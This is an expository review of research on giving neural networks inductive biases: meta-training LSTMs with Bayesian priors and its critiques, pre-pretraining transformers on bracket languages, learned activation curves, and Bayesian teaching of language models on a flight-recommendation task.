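The original procedure stopped after 6 passes through 10 training strings, or 15 passes through 100. Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes and tested the network on a million strings from each of the 56 languages. The training loss kept falling, but the test loss gradually rose for many languages. Other training schedules gave similar results.

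The rise was clearest when the training strings covered little of the language. One language contains strings that start with A and end with B, with any mix of A's and B's between. The test set had 13,717 different strings from this language, and only six of them were among the ten training strings. Another language contains strings of A's whose length is a power of two. Nearly 96 percent of its test strings were A or AA, which were both in the training set, so a network could do well on that test by memorizing.

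This is good evidence that the network's success depends on when training stops. It doesn't show that the starting weights had no lasting effect, because Well and colleagues tested only a meta-trained network, one of the 40 that McCoy and Griffiths had released. A network with random starting weights might have overfitted sooner or more severely.

The prior affects the meta-training objective by determining how often each practice language appears. The calculation in the first section applies to any method of turning examples into predictions, including MAML, so the Bayesian prediction would also give the lowest average loss in meta-training. But MAML has to reach that prediction in a few training steps, and nothing guarantees that an LSTM can do so. Meta-training also gives no reason to expect good predictions after many more steps than it prepared the network for.

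### How far the network can count

Well and colleagues also object that the F-score, which uses 25 strings, hides important failures. They tested whether the network ends strings of n A's and n B's at the right point. To pass for a given n, the network had to make the end of the string the most probable next symbol after the last B and at no earlier point.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | F-score | Largest n with correct ending |
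|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

After 1,000 training strings, the F-score was perfect, but the network ended strings too early when n exceeded 38, and the error grew with n. The Bayesian learner found the exact rule, which works for any n. An LSTM can also represent that rule, so its architecture doesn't explain the failure.

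These failures almost never affect strings sampled from the language. Each string stops growing with probability 1/3 after every pair, so the chance that n exceeds 38 is (2/3)³⁸, or about one in five million. However, the network's average loss was 12 percent above the best possible, and 8 percent above after 100,000 training strings. Most of that gap must come from short, common strings, so the network had not learned their probabilities exactly.

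The table also contains evidence in favor of meta-training. After training on only ten strings, with at most four A's each, the network ended strings correctly up to n = 51. Memorization can't explain this, but an imperfect counter could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each A adds 1 to a running total, each B subtracts 1.0133, and the string ends when the total falls below 0.5. This counter is correct up to n = 38 and stops one B too early at n = 39. A network could similarly learn something far more general than its training strings and still fall short of the exact grammar.

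### How starting weights can act as a prior

McCoy and Griffiths support their Bayesian interpretation with a 2018 result by Grant, Finn and colleagues, who showed that MAML can be read as estimating a prior. In this reading, each task has its own best weights, drawn from a shared distribution centered on MAML's starting weights. Training for only a few steps keeps the network's weights near that center, much as a prior would.

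A case with one weight shows the connection. Suppose the data favor θ = 10 and the starting weight is 0. A learner with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centered on 0 minimizes

½(θ − 10)² + ½λθ²,

where λ measures the strength of the prior. The minimum is at θ = 10/(1 + λ). Now remove the second term and take ordinary training steps of size 0.5 from θ = 0. The weight moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. These are exactly the answers that the learner with a prior would give for λ = 1, 1/3 and 1/7. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a prior, and each further step weakens it.

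According to Well and colleagues, Grant and colleagues established their result only for linear regression with a Gaussian prior over the weights and a squared penalty. An LSTM that learns grammars doesn't meet these conditions. The number of steps also matters, as the example shows, and MAML doesn't specify how many to take.

Even if the result did extend to LSTMs, it would concern a distribution over weights, and a bell curve around one set of weights need not favor grammars with short descriptions. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz similarly point out that MAML may estimate some prior, shaped by the network's architecture, without reproducing the one that generated the practice languages.

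Comparing the two learners' predictions instead of their F-scores would help. Lake and colleagues did this for the number game and found that the distilled network nearly matched its Bayesian model. But that network used in-context meta-learning, so its success doesn't show that MAML can do the same.

### Whether the network learns English quickly

The other published comment concerns English. In *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers accepts that the result would be important if correct, because it would mean that a language model with something like Universal Grammar, Noam Chomsky's proposed set of innate constraints on language, could serve as a model of how people acquire language. Bowers argues that the simulations don't support this conclusion. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models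 of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) summarize the objection as being that data efficiency didn't improve much.

McCoy and Griffiths's best reply is that an inductive bias can make little difference when a network is trained on 8.6 million words. With less text, distillation often improved perplexity substantially, and it did not make perplexity substantially worse at any combination of network size and amount of text.

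That answers the claim that the bias has no effect on English, but showing rapid learning requires measuring how much less text the network needs because of the bias. On formal languages, it needed about a tenth as much data. On the full English text, the distilled network's perplexity was 19.66, barely better than the 19.69 of the best earlier network, a transformer without a distilled prior. Bowers's objection therefore seems right for the full text. The gains with less text suggest that the bias reduces the amount of English needed, but no result yet shows a reduction comparable to the one on formal languages.

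Bowers and Mitchell also propose another sign of a human-like bias, difficulty learning languages that no human community would develop. They point out that ordinary language models often learn such "impossible" languages, including ones with partly reversed sentences, about as easily as real ones. The models struggle when the word order is scrambled differently for each sentence length, but Bowers and Mitchell attribute this to the greater complexity of the task. The network in the earlier syllable experiment passed a test of this general kind, since it took much longer to learn languages that reversed the intended constraints.

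### What starting weights can carry

Experiments on other tasks show that a network's starting weights can encode a great deal of inductive bias. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 networks of four designs on three kinds of task. They used Meta-SGD, which extends MAML by also learning how far and in which direction to adjust each weight.

In one task, networks learned to compute remainders after division. Networks meta-trained on odd divisors up to 39 had average squared errors of 0.8 to 2.5 on even divisors after one training step. Networks with random starting weights had errors of 4.7 to 35 after ten steps. Meta-training therefore helped networks learn new divisors that lay between the ones used in meta-training.

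However, meta-training did harm when all the new divisors were larger than the practiced ones. An LSTM kept fitting curves like those from its practice tasks, although the data clearly supported a different function. A Bayesian learner whose prior gave no probability to larger divisors would make a similar mistake. The practice distribution can restrict what a network infers. This fits the prior account better than the idea that networks acquire only general-purpose mechanisms. But this test concerns which functions the practice included, not how often each appeared.

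The architecture still limits what meta-training can achieve. In one test, networks had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. Meta-training raised the accuracy of transformers from 12 to 90 percent, but raised that of LSTMs only from 8 to 26 percent. When the practice characters came only from ancient alphabets, convolutional networks kept most of their accuracy, scoring 90 percent, while transformers fell to 55 percent. The LSTM result also shows that a network can benefit little from meta-training for reasons unrelated to counting.

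Tenenbaum and McCoy studied how meta-training organizes the weights a network reaches when it learns. In their simplest domain, each task alternates two numbers, as in "5 42 5 42". A meta-trained transformer learned any such task in one training step from 100 strings, with an average F-score of 1. Transformers with random starting weights averaged an F-score of 0.06 after five steps.

The researchers then treated all the weights of a trained network as one long list. They added the lists for "1 5 1 5" and "2 6 2 6" and subtracted the list for "2 5 2 5". The resulting network produced "1 6 1 6", although it had never trained on that task. Across 100 such combinations and ten sets of starting weights, the average F-score was again 1.

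A network could do this with the alternating pattern built in, changing only the two numbers. Tenenbaum and McCoy therefore also tested tasks with different rules, such as whether each number appears an odd or even number of times. For each set of starting weights, they tried several ways of describing the rules and kept the one that worked best. With those descriptions, transformers averaged 0.79 on the odd-or-even tasks, and LSTMs averaged 0.83 on tasks that varied the spacing between the numbers. Combining weights from networks with different meta-trained starting points failed completely, so each starting point seems to have its own arrangement.

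Tenenbaum and McCoy suggest that starting weights may contain both reusable mechanisms and constraints on how the network changes as it learns, which would make the two sides' accounts compatible. However, they have not shown that this combination causes rapid learning, and they have not tested whether a network prefers the kinds of task it practiced most often.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

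A better test would keep the mechanisms the same and change only the prior. It could use the languages AB, ABAB, ABABAB, … and AB, AABB, AAABBB, …, because both contain AB and have equally long descriptions. One group of networks would train on the nested language (AABB) in 90 percent of episodes and the repeating language (ABAB) in 10 percent. A second group would train on the reverse proportions. Before the main test, researchers would confirm that both groups could learn either language equally well from a few unambiguous strings, which would indicate that both had the necessary mechanisms.

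Each network would then train on the single string AB, which fits both languages. If each rule adds another AB with probability 0.5, the second-shortest string has probability 0.25 under both. A Bayesian learner with the first prior would give AABB a probability of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and ABAB a probability of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The second prior would reverse these values.

If meta-training installs the intended prior, the ratio of these probabilities should be close to 9 in one group and 1/9 in the other, and it should change predictably as the researchers vary the proportions. If it installs only mechanisms, the two groups should behave similarly. Showing the networks more copies of AB would also test Well and colleagues' objection. Those copies are equally probable under both rules, so a Bayesian learner would keep the ratio at 9 however many it saw, while a network that only started with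 good initial weights could move away from that ratio.

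## Giving language models priors before or after pretraining

Most of the networks in the last few sections were small and learned from far less text than modern language models do. Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), as Wilcox, Hu and colleagues note in *Bigger is not always better* (2025). With that much data, a designed bias may make little difference.

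Researchers have added priors to transformers at two points. Pre-pretraining trains a model on strings of meaningless symbols before the main training on text. After the main training, Bayesian teaching fine-tunes a model on the answers of a Bayesian model.

### Brackets before English

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky tried giving models priors before pretraining in 2020, when they trained LSTMs on music and artificial languages and then tested them on human language. In 2023, they found that formal languages with crossing dependencies transferred best. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) asked which formal languages suit a transformer. They used ordinary training instead of MAML, which had worked less well on transformers than on LSTMs in the grammar experiment. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) calls this kind of first stage a "soft" inductive bias, since it changes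 where later training starts without restricting what the network can learn.

Hu and colleagues compared four languages:

| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | `((()))` | One kind of bracket, and every opening bracket closes |
| k-Dyck | `([{}])` | Several kinds of bracket, properly nested |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | `([{])}` | Several kinds of bracket, which may cross |
| ww | `123123` | Any string followed by a copy of itself |

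Nested brackets resemble sentences like "the book that the boy bought fell", where "bought" goes with "the boy" and "fell" with "the book". Crossing brackets resemble some Swiss German sentences, where the links between nouns and verbs cross.

Hu and colleagues predicted that a useful language needs such dependencies and also a rule that transformers can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. They judged the second condition using C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting. A transformer can implement any C-RASP program, and earlier work suggests that transformers handle longer strings more reliably when a C-RASP program can express the rule.

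k-Shuffle Dyck needs only a separate count for each kind of bracket. Closing brackets of a kind must never outnumber the opening ones so far, and the totals must match at the end. The string `([)]` passes this test. k-Dyck forbids it, because the square bracket opened last and should close first. Checking that requires comparing pairs of positions, which C-RASP can't do. Copying is also beyond C-RASP, and 1-Dyck is within it but has only one kind of bracket. The theory therefore favors k-Shuffle Dyck.

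### How much text the brackets saved

The first stage was short. In the main experiments, a transformer with 160 million weights trained on k-Shuffle Dyck for 500 steps, or about 30 million tokens, and then on web text for 10,000 steps. To measure the saving, Hu and colleagues found the point at which the model matched the final loss of one trained only on web text. If x is the number of tokens in the first stage, y the number of text tokens needed to reach that loss, and Y the number the ordinary model used, then

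saving = 1 − (x + y)/Y.

The largest model had a billion weights. With brackets, it needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the same loss as it did after 1.63 billion tokens without them, a reduction of 33 percent. The loss falls slowly late in training, so even a small improvement in loss can correspond to many tokens of training.

The improvement was small, as the results for the smaller model show. Loss is the average logarithmic loss per token. The grammar score comes from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The last column gives the loss on passages that repeat a list of words.

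| First stage | Loss on web text | Grammar score | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 |
| ww | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 |

Training first on random integers made the loss worse. Strings that imitated the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples in k-Shuffle Dyck, but didn't follow its rule, helped less than k-Shuffle Dyck itself. Among the four durations tested, 500 steps worked best for k-Shuffle Dyck, and longer training on it led to a higher loss on text.

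The evidence for the C-RASP part of the theory is weaker. k-Dyck, which C-RASP can't express, produced almost the same loss as k-Shuffle Dyck and a slightly higher grammar score, but it needed about 1,000 steps and helped less with repeated lists.

A bigger problem is that the control with other web text did almost as well as k-Shuffle Dyck. Hu and colleagues report that each step on k-Shuffle Dyck replaced 7.15 steps of ordinary training, while each step on the other web text replaced 6.65. By the formula above, these rates give savings of 31 and 28 percent. Most of the small model's saving may therefore have come from training in two stages, each with its own gradual increase in the learning rate, and only a little from the brackets.

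Only the formal languages improved grammar, but the overall gain was less than a point and uneven. Accuracy on words like "ever", which are allowed only in certain contexts, rose from 51.7 to 58.3 percent. Accuracy on questions and relative clauses that separate a word from its usual position fell from 70.5 to 68.9 percent, although brackets might have been expected to help with such long-distance dependencies.

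### Larger models and stronger baselines

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested pre-pretraining on a larger scale and reached different conclusions. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 500 million to 7 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. After 21 billion tokens, pre-pretraining on k-Shuffle Dyck had raised the average score on ten general benchmarks by 0.8 points for the smallest models, 1.4 for those with 1 billion weights and 1.3 for those with 3 billion. Pre-pretraining on ordinary text made little difference.

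The benefit lasted through longer training but was smaller in the largest model. On the one data mixture used for both sizes, the average gain was 1.3 points with 3 billion weights and 0.6 with 7 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the larger model was trained on only a third as many tokens per weight, so size may not fully explain the smaller gain. With 3 billion weights, the model trained on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, and the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The researchers count this as a reduction of at least 21 billion tokens, with the bracket training using about 1 percent of the computation.

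The benefit may not come from grammar. The bracket language k-Shuffle Dyck improved the score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, in nine of 12 combinations of model size and training text, but only one of those gains was larger than the variation between checkpoints. Loss on repeated lists improved in all 12, and seven of those gains were larger than the variation between checkpoints. Neural cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to a fixed rule about their neighbors, have no nested grammar but helped almost as much as brackets. A task that only required removing duplicates from a list lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points.

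Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the useful tasks teach a model to find a particular earlier position in a sequence. Their explanation resembles the argument that meta-training gives LSTMs counters rather than a prior over grammars. Their explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing which tasks worked and did not isolate this ability in a new task.

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that the gain from pre-pretraining can depend on a weak baseline. They repeated an earlier experiment with cellular automata, using a model with 400 million weights trained on about 9 billion tokens of text, and pre-pretraining lowered perplexity by 5.4 percent. They then reduced the spread of the random starting values that represent the tokens from 1 to 0.02. This change alone improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9 percent, and pre-pretraining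 no longer made a detectable difference.

Even when the starting weights were tuned for every method, k-Shuffle Dyck and cellular automata helped a 336-million-weight model trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. The advantage was gone by 1 billion tokens. The bias therefore seems to matter most when the amount of text is close to what a person hears, much as the distilled grammar prior helped more when the network was trained on less English.

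Those models received the synthetic training on top of their ordinary training. When Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, synthetic data never gave a lower loss on ordinary text. Even with only 100 million tokens available, repeating the same text worked better than using part of the computation for brackets. Pre-pretraining also did not help their largest model, which had 881 million weights and trained on 50 billion tokens.

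They also found that models began to lose their ability to predict the synthetic data as soon as training switched to text. Mixing the synthetic data in throughout training prevented this but did not consistently improve performance on text. Hu and colleagues had reported that the attention heads most important for brackets remained unusually important for English. Both findings can be true if a model keeps some of the mechanisms it learned from brackets while losing the ability to predict them, but then it is hard to tell how much of the original bias remains.

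The two 2026 studies differ in what they measured and in their baselines. Yamaguchi and colleagues relied on benchmarks and used one initialization scheme, while Stern and colleagues relied mainly on loss and used models with fewer than a billion weights. Stern and colleagues also cite a replication of the k-Shuffle Dyck result that succeeded under the original conditions but not consistently with other model sizes, tokenizers and languages. No one has yet tested a model with several billion weights against a well-tuned baseline. For now, the better-supported claim is that the advantage in predicting text shrinks as the amount of text grows. It is unknown whether the benchmark gains would persist with better starting weights.

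### Matching a bias to the data

Hu and colleagues had a theory about which formal languages should work, but they still had to search for the best duration and number of bracket types. The theory also didn't predict that cellular automata would do about as well. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that different biases suit different parts of even a single language model's training data, which may make it difficult to choose a bias in advance.

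One method replaces a network's standard activation functions, the simple curves it applies to numbers passing through it, with two learned curves. Each curve is defined by 64 points, which training on one dataset adjusts. The curves are then frozen and used in new transformers, which are trained on the same dataset or another. Only these 128 numbers carry over from the first models to the new ones.

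Curves tuned to a dataset improved training on all seven datasets of English, code and mathematics. Those tuned on English usually also helped with code and did about as well as standard curves on mathematics. Those tuned on mathematics did worse than standard curves on English and code, and most didn't transfer well between types of math question. As a control, Teney and colleagues tuned curves on scrambled text, which kept the token frequencies but destroyed the order. The resulting curves worked very poorly, so the useful curves reflected more than how often each token occurs.

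The method finds a good bias by training on the data that the bias is meant for. It doesn't identify which properties of English or mathematics make a particular curve work well, and Teney and colleagues say that more work is needed to explain the transfer between datasets. Their conclusions rest on more than 6,000 trained models, but these had only 40 to 120 million weights, and whether the benefit persists in larger language models is unknown. The biases also aren't human ones, since they were chosen only for how well a network learned.

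### Teaching a trained model to update its beliefs

After pretraining, a language model has many expectations about people, and the problem is often that it doesn't revise them. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha et al., 2025) studied this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then is told which one the simulated user prefers.

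Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four features. A price weight of −1, for example, means a strong preference for cheap flights. The user picks the flight with the highest weighted sum of features. Excluding the user who is indifferent to everything, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

Because there are only 624 possible users, a program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all users as equally likely, and after each round it eliminates those who would have chosen a different flight. It then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight with the highest total under that average.

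Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on 6,240 five-round conversations. In Bayesian teaching, the model learned to repeat the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. In "oracle" teaching, it learned to give the user's actual choice every time. The table shows accuracy on new sets of flights after one round and after five, where guessing would give 33 percent:

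| Recommender | No fine-tuning | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37% | 50 → 61% | 57 → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38% | 48 → 62% | 57 → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37% | 43 → 53% | 55 → 68% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 → 81% | – | – |
| People | 39 → 47% | – | – |

The original models learned almost nothing from four more rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models that haven't been fine-tuned often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. Fine-tuning took about an hour per model on four Nvidia H100 processors.

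### Why uncertain guesses taught more than correct answers

An oracle's answer depends on the user's true preferences, which the model can't see. Suppose the choices so far are consistent with ten equally likely users, of whom six would pick Flight 1 next, three Flight 2 and one Flight 3. If their average weights also favor Flight 1, the Bayesian Assistant recommends it in every such conversation. The oracle recommends Flight 3 in one conversation out of ten, although nothing in that conversation points to it. A model trained on the oracle's answers has to separate the useful pattern from these unpredictable answers.

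Given enough conversations, a model that sees only correct answers should still be able to learn their probabilities, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as the calculation in the first section showed. Bayesian teaching may help only by removing noise from a limited set of examples. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they fine-tuned on more conversations, so noise is probably not the full explanation.

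Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal activity of the fine-tuned models, concentrating on Gemma. Gemma matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84 percent of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69 percent after oracle teaching. Using simple linear models, they could extract estimates of the user's preferences from both versions, but less accurately from the oracle-taught one.

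The researchers then put each version's estimates into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. Agreement rose by 2 points for the Bayesian-taught model and by 9 for the oracle-taught one. The oracle-taught model therefore contained information about the user that it wasn't fully using. When the researchers replaced part of a model's internal activity with a pattern for a different preference, the Bayesian-taught model often changed its recommendation to match, while the oracle-taught model did so only slightly more often than chance.

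Bayesian teaching seems to have improved both the estimates and their use. The Bayesian-taught model was still only an approximation, and Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that it is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. The relevant information was spread over many layers and positions, and changing a single one had no effect on the recommendations.

### New domains and real users

The skill carried over to tasks that were not part of the fine-tuning. These are final-round accuracies without fine-tuning, after oracle teaching and after Bayesian teaching on flights:

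| Model | Choosing hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 53 / 66% | 54 / 61 / 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 / 56 / 65% | 59 / 63 / 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 / 48 / 59% | 43 / 66 / 69% |

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task. Web shopping is a better test because it uses descriptions of real products, and its range of possible preferences is too large for an exact Bayesian program. Models fine-tuned directly on shopping did better still, but the flight conversations cost much less to produce than real shopping data would.

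Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people state their preferences and choose flights. Bayesian teaching again beat oracle teaching, but it did not clearly beat the original in every model family. The original models did well from the first round because many people want cheap flights, but these models didn't improve after that. The Bayesian Assistant's uniform prior treats a preference for expensive flights as just as likely as a preference for cheap ones.

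With these human users, the Bayesian-taught models were more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. People's choices sometimes contradicted their stated preferences, and the Assistant permanently rules out any preference that conflicts with a single choice, so one careless choice can eliminate the right answer. The language models learned from the Assistant's recommendations but did not acquire such a strict rule.

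### A normative target

People performed much worse than the Bayesian Assistant when they made the recommendations. The 720 participants' accuracy improved significantly with more evidence, but only from 39 to 47 percent. An unmodified Qwen model with 32 billion weights went from 42 to 49 percent, much closer to the participants than any Bayesian-taught model was. Qiu and colleagues wanted a model that reasons as it should, and they expect AI assistants to follow normative standards in most applications rather than reproduce people's departures from them.

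Bayesian teaching therefore instills a human bias only where people roughly follow Bayes' rule. On this task, people do learn from the user's choices, but they learn much less from each one than Bayes' rule prescribes. To model human recommendations, a language model would need further tuning on people's answers, as in the two-stage method of Lake and colleagues, and its recommendations would probably get worse.

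There is no evidence yet on whether Bayesian teaching helps larger models less. Qiu and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune larger models, and Tsvilodub and colleagues studied the models that Qiu's team had fine-tuned. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 reached 58 percent in the final round with 70 billion weights and 38 percent with 8 billion, so the larger model has less room to improve. But Gemma 2 gained only three points from a threefold increase in size, and none of these models belongs to the newer generation trained to reason in words before answering.
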